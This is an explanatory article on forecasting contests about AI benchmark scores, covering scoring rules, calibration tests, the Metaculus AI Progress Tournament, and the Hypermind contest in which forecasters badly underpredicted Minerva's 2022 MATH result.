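# Forecasting contests on AI benchmark scores and their systematic errors

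## How a benchmark score is forecast and graded

Organizers of forecasting contests on AI benchmarks ask people to predict how well AI systems will do on a named test by a fixed date, then rank or pay the forecasters once the result is in. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Such contests date from 2019, when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of forecasts from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). In the best-known result so far, forecasters on another platform, Hypermind, predicted in 2021 that the best AI system would solve 12.7% of the problems in a mathematics test called MATH by June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%.

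A gap that wide may show that people underrate AI progress, but a single miss can also come from bad luck or from too much confidence in a reasonable guess. Telling these explanations apart requires some formal tools.

### What forecasters predict

In most benchmark questions, forecasters predict the highest score that any AI system will have reached on a given test by a given date. Researchers call the highest public score the state of the art, or SOTA. In Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, the answer is the best accuracy on the MMLU test by June 30 of each year from a model not trained specifically on MMLU's data. The developer need not release the model, but the result has to appear in a published paper or through a lab's official channel, and a public leaderboard settles doubtful cases.

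A question resolves when its outcome is settled under its stated rules, and the lead time is the time between a forecast and that resolution. An accurate forecast shows more foresight when the lead time is longer. In *AI Performance on MATH Dataset Before 2025*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users to forecast the best MATH score by the start of 2025. The question resolved at 94.8%, and the crowd's last forecast was 95%. By then the crowd had three years of published results to draw on, so its early forecasts are the better test of foresight.

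Grading still involves some human judgment. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, helped build both tests, commissioned the Hypermind contest and had the final say on ambiguous MATH results. He also entered his own forecast, and in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) he conceded that being both forecaster and referee was "perhaps a bit sketchy", though he expected most cases to be clear.

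MATH consists of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions, 5,000 of them reserved for testing. One of the easier problems is to count the different pairs a boy can pick from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles (the answer is seven). A computer marks the final answer right or wrong, with no partial credit. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, found that language models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues also calculated that, on the existing trend, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, which is more than anyone could build. This estimate was available to people forecasting MATH scores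 in 2021.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is broader, with 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, and easier to guess at, since every question has four options and blind guessing earns 25%. A typical medical question describes a patient with low calcium after thyroid surgery and lists four blood vessels that the surgeon might have damaged. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Paid online workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the team estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess.

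### Why contests ask for a distribution

A single prediction of 12.7% doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. If the actual score is 50%, someone who thought 12.7% most likely but gave 50% a fair chance has made a much smaller mistake than someone who ruled 50% out. Contests therefore ask for a probability distribution over all possible scores. The median forecast is the value that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below. A 90% credible interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the result, usually with a 5% chance on each side.

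In July 2022, Steinhardt forecast the best MATH score as of June 30, 2023. His median was 73%, and he gave a 10% chance each to a score below 55% and a score above 90%. The result was 69.6%. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) places it at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning that he had put 41% of his probability below it. This share is the outcome percentile, which statisticians call the probability integral transform. It is written u = F(y), where y is the result and F(y) is the forecast probability of a score up to y.

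In an invented example, a forecaster gives a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a median of 40% and a 90% interval from 25% to 55%, and the result is 60%. The interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the median, so one standard deviation is 15/1.645, or about 9.1 points. The result is 20 points above the median, or 2.19 standard deviations. About 98.6% of the distribution falls below 60%, which makes the outcome percentile about 98.6. If the forecaster's probabilities were right, a result this far above the median would occur in about one of every 70 questions.

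### Scoring rules and honesty

Outcome percentiles describe misses but do not rank forecasters, so organizers rank them with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and a result into points. A poorly chosen formula can reward people for misreporting their beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster can never expect to score better by misreporting her beliefs.

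The classic proper rule is the logarithmic score, which goes back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, on a yes-or-no question a forecast of 100% on the correct answer scores 0, the maximum, and a forecast of 0% scores minus infinity.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. Under the logarithmic score, if she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or about −0.61. Exaggerating to 90% lowers it to −0.76, because the penalty is much larger in the 30% of cases where the event doesn't happen. Hedging at 50% gives −0.69. Whatever she believes, she gets the best expected score by reporting it honestly.

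A linear scoring rule, under which a forecaster's score is the probability they placed on the correct answer, rewards overconfidence. A forecaster who believes one of two answers is 70% likely to be correct would average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by reporting that belief honestly, but 0.70 by claiming to be certain.

Because a benchmark score can take many values, the logarithmic rule uses probability density, roughly the probability assigned to each percentage point around the result. The forecaster in the invented case gave a density of about 0.4% per point near 60%, for a score of ln 0.004, or −5.5. Someone who knew nothing and spread probability evenly from 0 to 100 would have given 1% per point and received a better score, −4.6. Prieto used this kind of even spread as the baseline for chance when he graded Metaculus.

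Under this rule, one confident miss can outweigh a long run of good forecasts. The continuous ranked probability score is gentler because it gives credit for probability placed near the result. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the absolute error in points. Gneiting and Raftery point out that, under either rule, two forecasters' average scores are directly comparable only if both answered the same questions. Otherwise, a low average may only mean that the questions were hard.

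### Low medians, narrow intervals and bad luck

The forecaster who predicted 40% when the score turned out to be 60% may have made either of two errors, or neither. Her median may have been too low, which is underprediction. Her median may instead have been reasonable but her interval too narrow, which is overconfidence. Or her forecast may have been sound, and the result was a 1-in-70 outcome. The table shows how some other forecasts would be graded against the same 60% result.

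| Forecast | Median | 90% interval | Outcome percentile | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 25–55% | 99th | −5.5 |
| Higher median, same width | 55% | 40–70% | 71st | −3.3 |
| Same median, double width | 40% | 10–70% | 86th | −4.4 |
| Even spread from 0 to 100 | 50% | 5–95% | 60th | −4.6 |

Raising the median helps most here, but we only know that in hindsight. If the result had been 40%, the original forecast would have beaten all the others, so we can't tell from one outcome which change the forecaster needs to make. Still, overconfidence is common enough to suspect. Steinhardt thinks most novice forecasters underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be, and he credits practice for the wider upper tail of his own MATH forecast for 2024.

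### Testing for bias over many questions

With enough questions, the three explanations produce different patterns of outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if her probabilities match how often things happen, so nine in ten of her 90% intervals contain the result. One result in ten should land below her 10th percentile, one in ten between her 10th and 20th, and so on. The outcome percentiles of an unbiased, well-calibrated forecaster are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1.

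Unlike bad luck, systematic errors distort that even spread in recognizable ways, which Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) describe in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. If intervals are too narrow, results pile up at both ends and a histogram of the percentiles is U-shaped. If intervals are too wide, the histogram has a hump in the middle. Biased forecasts make it slope, and if a forecaster habitually underpredicts AI scores, the percentiles cluster near 1.

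Prieto ran this test on Metaculus' AI forecasts. He first flipped the questions on which a lower number meant faster progress, so that a high percentile always meant that forecasters had underestimated the pace. He then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the observed percentiles and an even spread, to check whether chance could explain that gap.

This test has little power in small contests. For example, if five questions have outcome percentiles of 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97, all five results are above the median forecast, which looks like strong evidence that the forecasts were too low. An even spread would put 55% of results below 0.55, and here there are none, so the largest gap is 0.55. The test doesn't reject an even spread at the usual 5% level, because with five questions the gap has to exceed about 0.56.

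Errors on different questions can also have the same cause. In June 2023, GPT-4 held the MMLU record and a version of it with extra training on mathematics held the MATH record, so anyone who failed to foresee GPT-4 missed both. The standard test treats two such misses as independent, so it overstates the evidence for a general bias.

Forecasts can pass the test and still be biased. Gneiting and colleagues discuss a forecaster who gives each question at random to one of three students, one who leans high, one who leans low and one who is too vague. Every forecast is wrong, yet the percentiles come out almost perfectly even. Pooled contest results can hide a bias in the same way if forecasts that are too low on one kind of question offset forecasts that are too high on another.

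Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a forecast is useful. In the same simulation, a forecaster who ignored all current information and always gave the long-run range was well calibrated, but her 90% intervals were about 40% wider than those of an ideal forecaster. Gneiting and colleagues recommend looking for the sharpest, or most concentrated, forecasts among those that are calibrated.

### Log odds

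Percentage points are an awkward scale for scores that can't exceed 100%. A forecaster who gives a median of 90% with a margin of 15 points either way has allowed for a score of 105%. Equal gains also differ in how many errors a system must eliminate. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of its errors, while going from 89% to 99% removes nearly all of them.

The usual remedy is to convert a score p into log odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1, 88% becomes 2 and 95% becomes 3. If a system scores 50% this year and 73% next year, a straight line through the percentages gives 96% the year after and then 119%. A straight line in log odds gives 88% and then 95%. Plotted as percentages, the log-odds line is the upper half of an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. Margins of error calculated in log odds also stay between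 0% and 100%. For example, a margin of one unit either side of 90% runs from 77% to 96%.

Whether real scores follow such a curve has to be checked against data, and scores on multiple-choice tests need to be adjusted for guessing. The expected score from random guessing on MMLU is 25%, so GPT-3's 43.9% was only about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

### Who makes the forecasts

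The most common source of forecasts is a platform such as Metaculus or Hypermind, where many people answer the same question and the platform combines their answers into one distribution. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions, and seldom have a background in AI. Domain experts know the subject, here usually machine learning, but may never have made probability forecasts that were later graded.

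Many groups of forecasters are hard to classify. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* covers a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Of these, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of them had five years or less. Groups also influence each other, so agreement between two of them is not always independent confirmation. Steinhardt moved his 2022 forecast slightly toward the Metaculus crowd's, and at least one participant in a later tournament cited his account of the missed forecast on the MATH benchmark as a warning not to underestimate progress.

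Once someone has chosen the method, a statistical model can forecast scores without human judgment. The simplest method is trend extrapolation, which extends a curve fitted to past scores. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six methods, some of which work in two steps. One of these uses a language model's release date to predict its Elo rating, a chess-style rating based on people's choices between the answers of competing systems, then uses that rating to predict its benchmark score. The researchers backtested the methods on 38 language models whose scores they already had. They warned that their forecasts might be too low because their methods left out recent gains from letting systems compute for longer before they answer.

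## The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, 2019–2023

The tournament began with a $100,000 contract that Open Philanthropy recommended in July 2019. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2019), a grant record from a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, gives the purpose as forecasting the future of machine learning. Forecasting opened in December 2020. The 111 questions had lead times from six months to more than six years, and they came in four types:

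- Benchmark questions asked for the record score on tests such as ImageNet (labeling photographs) and SQuAD 2.0 (answering questions about a passage).
- Computing questions covered the speed of the world's top supercomputers, the performance per dollar of graphics chips (GPUs) and the size of the largest AI training run.
- Publication questions asked how many new papers would appear in fields such as computer vision.
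- Economic questions covered figures such as Alphabet's market value and the weight of technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index.

### Rounds and prizes

Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) offered $50,000 in prizes, of which $6,500 went to essays. The organizers split the questions into three rounds of about 30, looking roughly 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. The last round also contained questions looking six years ahead. To win a forecasting prize, a participant had to answer every question in a round. Metaculus averaged each person's score over the time a question was open, which rewarded early forecasts, and gave extra points for beating the crowd. The questions with the longest lead times did not count toward prizes.

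Only 76 forecasters appear on the leaderboard for the two-year round in Metaculus' *Contests*, and just 25 of them answered all 26 scored questions. Hypermind ran the same questions in parallel under a $121,124 contract, separate from the MATH contest that Steinhardt commissioned, but the published analysis covers only Metaculus.

### Bias by question type

By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer. Prieto graded the "Metaculus prediction" for each one as it stood when the question closed to new forecasts. The platform makes this prediction by combining users' forecasts, with more weight on people with good records, and then pushing the result toward the extremes. The simpler "community prediction" is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

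With all 69 questions pooled, he found no evidence of bias. The largest gap between the outcome percentiles and an even spread was about 0.13, and with 69 questions it would have to exceed about 0.16 to count as significant. But the types of question differed sharply. Prieto's percentiles for the individual questions give these averages, where a figure above the 50th means that AI moved faster than forecasters expected:

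| Question type | Resolved questions | Average outcome percentile | 95% confidence interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63rd | 52nd–74th |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37th | 21st–54th |
| Computing power | 10 | 24th | 8th–40th |
| Publication counts | 17 | 23rd | 13th–32nd |

Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and publications. Their forecasts on the economic questions were also too high, but chance could explain that error. The pooled result looked unbiased because the errors offset each other, so it depends on the mix of questions. Without the publication questions, the overall average would have been the 51st percentile, and without the benchmark questions it would have been the 27th.

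Prieto tested the difference between the types in two ways. First, he calculated the confidence intervals in the table. The benchmark percentiles have a standard deviation of about 31 points, so the average of 32 of them has a standard error of 31/√32, or about 5.5. Multiplying by 2.04, the t-distribution value for a sample of this size, gives a margin of about 11 points either side of the 63rd percentile. This interval doesn't overlap with those for computing power or publications, but it overlaps with the economic one by about 2 points.

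His second test was a regression that estimated how far each of the other question types fell below benchmarks. The differences were about 26 points for economic indicators, 39 for computing power and 40 for publications, all with p-values below 0.01. This test is less ambiguous about the economic questions because it examines the difference directly, whereas two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the averages is significant at the 5% level.

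Both statistical tests treat the questions as independent, which they weren't. The 32 benchmark questions covered 11 benchmarks and two indices, most of them at two or three dates. The publication questions repeatedly covered the same few research fields. The uncertainty is therefore greater than the table shows.

### Where the benchmark misses came from

COCO tests object detection, in which a system draws boxes around the objects in a photograph and labels them. In the Metaculus question *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be* (2020), 35 people forecast the record for June 2021. The crowd's median was 57.5, with half its probability between 57.4 and 57.9, and the result was 58.7. Forecasters had expected the record to barely move, but a new paper beat it about a month after the question closed. Although the median was only 1.2 points too low, the result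 fell at the 97th percentile of the Metaculus prediction, which scored worse than an even spread of probability would have.

The crowd median in Metaculus (2021) for February 2023 was 62.8 on the same test, and the actual result was 65.4. The error was larger in points, but forecasters had given a wider range, and the result fell at the 78th percentile of their prediction.

The benchmark questions as a group show the same pattern. The average outcome percentile was the 77th for questions about June 2021, the 65th for January 2022 and the 47th for February 2023. So forecasters underpredicted mainly on the questions with the shortest lead times, where they clustered too tightly around the existing record.

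Over two years, some forecasts were too high. The record on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari video game used to test learning systems, stayed at 43,791 points, while the median forecast for February 2023 was nearly 1.5 million. On WikiSQL, which tests systems on turning plain questions into database queries, forecasters expected 91.6% and the record stayed at 87.8%. A record can stall because researchers have moved on to other tests, so these results are weak evidence of what AI could do.

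### Accuracy

The tournament's average logarithmic score was 0.701. On Metaculus' scale, a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the possible range scores zero. The scale is in base 2, so 0.701 means forecasters typically gave the actual result about 1.6 times the probability density of an even spread. The average for all resolved numerical questions on the site was 2.17, or about 4.5 times the density. About 70% of the tournament's forecasts beat the even spread.

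Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance". He suggested that the AI questions may have been harder, or that they attracted less or poorer effort despite the prizes. Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, raised two objections in the discussion below Prieto's post:

1. Even a perfect forecast doesn't beat an even spread every time. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice gives more than an even share of probability to totals from 5 to 9, which come up only two times in three.
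2. Many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus, so comparing them with the site's average at closing time is unfair. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat.

A few very low scores also have a large effect on the average. Forecasters expected the best graphics chips to deliver about 69 units of performance per dollar in January 2022, but the figure was 23 because prices had soared, which Prieto blamed on supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. That question scored −5.67, and an earlier one on the same measure scored −8.07. Without these two, the tournament average would have been about 0.93.

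Scores did not improve with more forecasts or more forecasters. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and Prieto thought this was probably already past the point where extra people help much.

He also found no relation between lead time and accuracy, but his test could have missed a substantial drop in accuracy at longer lead times. His 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.002 to 0.002 points of score per day, or about 0.7 points in either direction over a year, which is as large as the average score.

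### The earlier record

Two years before Prieto, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, found a hint of the opposite bias. His *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) examined 64 resolved AI questions. It used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, so that late news would not make the crowd look more accurate.

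The clearest sign that the crowd predicted too many events came from 41 yes-or-no questions, most of which asked whether some development would happen by a given date. The crowd's probabilities added up to about 17.5 expected events, but 11 happened. If the questions were independent and the crowd's probabilities were right, the chance of 11 or fewer was about 2.5%. Dillon noted that AI developments tend to speed up or slow down together, so the true chance was higher. When he used the probabilities of more skeptical forecasters (the 25th percentile of the crowd), the calculated chance rose to 25%.

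The other questions gave little evidence of bias in either direction. Progress was faster than forecast on eight of the 16 numerical questions and slower on the other eight. Only two results fell within the middle 50% of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have, so forecasters were overconfident. Six of seven questions about when something would happen resolved earlier than predicted, but this is weak evidence of bias because questions about events that happen early resolve first. Dillon described his overall evidence of excessive optimism as weak.

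Metaculus had also run a separate series of AI questions in late 2019 and early 2020, answered by its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Thirty-four of these had resolved by the time of Prieto's analysis, and he found no evidence of bias. The average score on the 11 numerical questions was 1.766, much better than in the tournament. Forecasts on the 23 yes-or-no questions may have been underconfident. His estimate implies that events given a 70% chance happened about 85% of the time, but its uncertainty interval just includes perfect calibration.

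In May 2023, Metaculus published a review by its own staff of 152 resolved AI questions. It scored yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The community prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus prediction 0.182. On numerical questions, their continuous ranked probability scores were 0.096 and 0.103, against 0.172 for a forecast spread evenly over the possible range. The staff estimated a less than 0.1% chance that their advantage over the even spread was due to luck.

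The Metaculus prediction did slightly worse than the simple crowd forecast on the numerical questions. Mühlbacher explained that the crowd was already overconfident on its worst questions, and the Metaculus prediction made this worse by pushing the forecast toward the extremes. Some of the error in the tournament may therefore come from the formula that combined the forecasts.

### Why the results disagree

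No bias was detected in the 11 numerical questions from 2019–2020, but the sample is too small to rule out one as large as Prieto found. If these questions had the same average percentile and spread as the tournament's benchmark questions, the 95% interval for the average would run from about the 42nd to the 84th percentile, which includes the unbiased value of 50.

The analyses also covered different kinds of question. A yes-or-no question can resolve "no" because nobody attempted the task or the team never submitted its work to a journal, and Dillon found examples of both. In such cases, forecasters who judged the technology correctly would still have looked too optimistic. On a benchmark question, the record can only stay the same or improve, so a forecaster who bets heavily on no change can only underestimate progress.

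The two analyses also differ in timing. Dillon's yes-or-no questions were all open for less than a year, with a median of 77 days, and he used early forecasts. Prieto used the forecasts at closing, up to two years before the questions resolved. Neither analysis is wrong on its own terms, but their totals reflect different mixtures of technical judgment, publishing habits and luck.

### How far to trust the pattern

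Prieto read his results as consistent with AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and economic impact lagged behind, but he gave reasons to doubt this interpretation. Several of the other measures had little to do with AI. The supercomputers in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest, mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the leading machines had no graphics chips. Over six months, the number of new papers may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

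The errors on the two questions about the largest AI training run are harder to dismiss because these questions concern AI directly. Forecasters aimed too high on both, and their median for February 2023 was about 80% above the actual figure. The errors on economic questions have a more ordinary explanation, which is that technology shares slumped in 2022. The median forecast for Alphabet's market value in February 2023 was 75% too high.

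Asked how much of the benchmark result might be due to chance, Prieto said he was about 80% confident that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress up to then. He did not expect the bias to continue unchanged, because they had probably learned from it, as he had.

His other main doubt was about the period covered, because most of the forecasts came due before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The last graded results date from February 2023. Two of the tournament's longest questions, Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Object Detection Performance Index* (2021) and a sister question on image classification, are not due to resolve until December 13, 2026. The two indices stood at 135 and 129 in February 2023, and the crowd's final medians were 188 and 204.

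## The first year of the Hypermind contest, 2021–2022

In August 2021, before the Metaculus tournament's two-year questions had resolved, Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned a forecasting contest on Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two other questions, which Steinhardt left out of his evaluation, were about the computing power that countries and organizations use for AI. Open Philanthropy paid for the forecasts.

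Forecasting stayed open until the end of September, so the shortest lead time was nine months. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four dates. Across the whole contest, prizes rose from $3,000 for the 2022 results to $12,000 for the 2025 results. Hypermind's forecasters typically earn money under a proper scoring rule, and here they entered a full probability distribution for each date. With 60 to 70 people sharing a pool, the average reward was only about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per forecast. Because they were competing for a fixed pool, participants had little reason to share their reasoning.

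### The four tests and the 2022 results

Two of the tests were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something-Something v2, measures how well a system recognizes actions in short videos. *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of about 169,000 training videos and 20,000 validation videos in 174 classes. The classes depend on movement, such as pushing something from left to right, so a system can't do well just by recognizing objects.

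The fourth test measures robustness. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories, and ordinary image classifiers label nearly all of them correctly. An attacker can fool those classifiers by changing the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. In the usual version of the test, an attack program may change each color value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255 and searches for the changes most likely to cause a mistake. Robust accuracy is the share of images the classifier still labels correctly.

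The table compares the crowd's central forecasts for June 2022 with the results. A positive error means that AI did better than forecast.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in log odds | Where the result fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.9 | Far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.4 | Far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
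| Something-Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.1 | Upper tail, but not implausible |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.2 | Lower tail, but not implausible |

If the crowd's 90% intervals had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more results falling outside their intervals would have been about 5%. But large language models set the new records on both MATH and MMLU, so the two big misses are closer to a single error than to two independent ones.

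In 2021, the forecasters expected MATH scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The June 2022 result nearly matched their forecast for 2025. According to a 2023 post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, they had thought any score above 20% in the first year extremely unlikely.

*Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* lists an MMLU score of 60.0% for DeepMind's Gopher on December 8, 2021. That was ten weeks after forecasting closed, and the score was already above the crowd's prediction for June 2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla then reached 67.5% in March 2022. It had 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and its developers concluded that labs had been training large models on too little text.

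How much progress the crowd expected on MMLU depends on the starting score. Planned Obsolescence uses 44%, the score of GPT-3 without extra training, while one participant's notes, published in 2021, put the record at 49.8%. The forecast thus implied a gain of 7 to 13 points, and the actual gain was 18 to 24.

The video forecast was close to the result. A system that Tong and colleagues first described in March 2022 scored 75.4%, almost exactly the figure at which the question resolved. They trained it to reconstruct video clips with 90% or more of each clip hidden, which let it learn from the benchmark's own videos with no outside data.

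### Robustness went the other way

The robustness test was the only one on which AI fell short of the crowd's forecast. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reported a best score of 65.87%, from a 2020 system trained with additional images from outside CIFAR-10. By June 2022 the record was 66.6%, a gain of less than one percentage point, while the crowd had expected a gain of about four and a half points.

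Forecasters had some warning that progress might be slow, because Rebuffi and colleagues had reported in March 2021 that gains from new methods had slowed dramatically over the previous two years. But the same paper may have encouraged optimism, since it also described an improvement from about 57% to 64.2%, the largest in those two years among systems that used no outside images. The new score was still below the 2020 record. Forecasters who expected more gains of that size would have predicted scores that were too high, while assuming that the slowdown would continue would have given a forecast close to the actual result.

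The standard defense is to attack a classifier during training and teach it the right labels for the altered images. Rebuffi and colleagues found that when images are scarce, the classifier eventually gets worse on new images while still improving on the ones it has trained on. Adding half a million images eliminated the problem. A shortage of suitable data therefore partly held back robustness research in 2021.

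Steinhardt found the contrast between the robustness result and the other three somewhat worrying, because it suggested that AI's capabilities were advancing quickly while its safety properties were advancing slowly. Four benchmarks over less than a year are weak evidence for that, and only one of them concerned safety. The forecasters predicted scores above the existing record on all four tests, and their robustness forecast was too high, which counts against the simpler reading that they underestimated progress on everything.

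### What produced the MATH jump

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model that Google announced on June 30, 2022, the day the questions resolved. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) describes how Google built Minerva from PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters that it had introduced that April. PaLM was about three times the size of GPT-3 but scored only 8.8% on MATH. If a bigger general model had been the only advance that year, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have looked reasonable or even slightly high.

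The largest change was in the training text. The team continued PaLM's training on a collection that included 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of technical material, 21 billion from scientific papers and 17.5 billion from web pages containing mathematics. Such material had been scarce in earlier training sets because the programs that clean up web text for language models often strip out the symbols and formatting that give a formula its meaning (Dyer and Gur-Ari, *Minerva*, 2022). Google's team kept formulas such as E = mc² whole. With the extra training, the model's score rose from 8.8% to 33.6%.

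Minerva also wrote out its reasoning. Before each test question, the team showed it four solved problems from MATH's training set, and the model then wrote a similar line-by-line solution ending in a marked final answer. One problem was to find where the line through (5, 10) parallel to y = 4x + 6 crosses the y-axis. A smaller version of Minerva wrote y − 10 = 4(x − 5), simplified this to y = 4x − 10, set x to 0 and answered −10. Writing out the steps helps because the model can use each line to produce the next.

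Researchers had only recently taken up this method, known as chain-of-thought prompting. Steinhardt took the PaLM results to show that it added about 40 points on a set of grade-school word problems and between 5 and 25 on other tasks. It can't by itself explain the jump on MATH, because PaLM was probably also given worked examples when it scored 8.8%.

In the last step, the team had Minerva generate 64 solutions per problem instead of one and took the most common final answer. This raised the score from 33.6% to 50.3% without further training. Lewkowycz and colleagues' explanation is that there are many ways to get a problem wrong and usually very few to get it right.

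Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 30% of its attempts and no single wrong answer in more than 10%. In 64 attempts, the correct answer gets about 19 votes and the most common wrong one about 6, so the vote is almost always right. Voting doesn't help when a model keeps making the same mistake, because that mistake gets the most votes.

Google tested three sizes of model, which makes it possible to separate the effects:

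| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

With voting, even the smallest Minerva model, about a twentieth the size of GPT-3, scored twice the crowd's forecast. The middle one, with about 6 × 10^10 parameters, passed 40%, a score that would have required about 10^35 parameters on the trend of early 2021. The MATH team had written that substantial progress would probably need better algorithms and not just larger models, and had never presented the trend as a prediction. Forecasters who relied on it had to assume that no such improvement in algorithms would come within a year.

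Google's researchers also ran davinci-002, then OpenAI's newest public model, on the same test. It scored 19.1%, which, like Minerva's score, was well above the crowd's forecast.

### Whether the 50.3% was real

Minerva's surprising score might reflect a flaw in the test, because only the final answer counts and a model can get credit for bad reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues read the 62-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 randomly chosen questions and estimated that 8% of its correct answers used faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% on the hardest problems. If the overall rate were the same for the largest model, removing those answers would lower its score to about 46%.

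The other worry was memorization, since some MATH problems and their solutions are on the web. The team ran three checks:

- They took the 100 correctly solved problems on which the model's votes agreed most, searched the mathematical web pages in the training data for similar passages and read the 250 closest matches. None contained the problems.
- They rewrote 20 problems that the model had solved, changing the wording or the numbers. Accuracy did not clearly fall.
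- They threw out generated solutions that closely resembled the official ones and recounted the votes, and the score held up.

The rewriting test was small, and all three tests used the 62-billion-parameter model rather than the one that set the record. Still, the forecast would have been close only if memorization explained most of the 37.6-point miss, and the team found no evidence of an effect that large.

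### Whether better forecasters would have seen it coming

The crowd may have been bad at forecasting benchmark scores. The rewards were low, the platform limited how wide a distribution people could enter, and many of Hypermind's forecasters were more used to geopolitical questions. Steinhardt raised these possibilities, and he had two other forecasts to weigh against them.

Eli Lifland, who had ranked first on the overall leaderboard of INFER, another forecasting platform, published his contest entries in 2021. He expected slower progress than the crowd did on every question about the pace of AI, and was particularly skeptical of the crowd's MATH forecast for 2025. The 2022 MATH result was above his 95th percentile. He later called his forecast "quite poor", and thought it 90% likely that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile if he could have entered a distribution of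 any shape.

In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland (2022) reports that he finished the first year 70th out of 146. He did slightly better than average despite missing badly on MATH and MMLU, so the errors can't have been confined to a few careless entrants. His rank also depends on the other questions in the contest, and it doesn't measure how well the best forecasters did on MATH.

The other forecast addresses the complaints about pay and software more directly. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The group used a different tool that didn't constrain the shape of the distribution. The 50.3% reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of this forecast, so Samotsvety had given roughly a one-in-four chance that the record would be higher than that in 2026. Because a record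 can't fall, the group's implied chance of reaching 50.3% by 2022 must have been lower still, probably much lower.

General pessimism about AI doesn't explain this. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, describes Samotsvety, his own group, as relatively bullish on the changes AI will bring. The two checks overlap, however, because Lifland was a member of Samotsvety. If he contributed to its MATH forecast or discussed the question with its members, the agreement between the two checks is weaker evidence than it looks.

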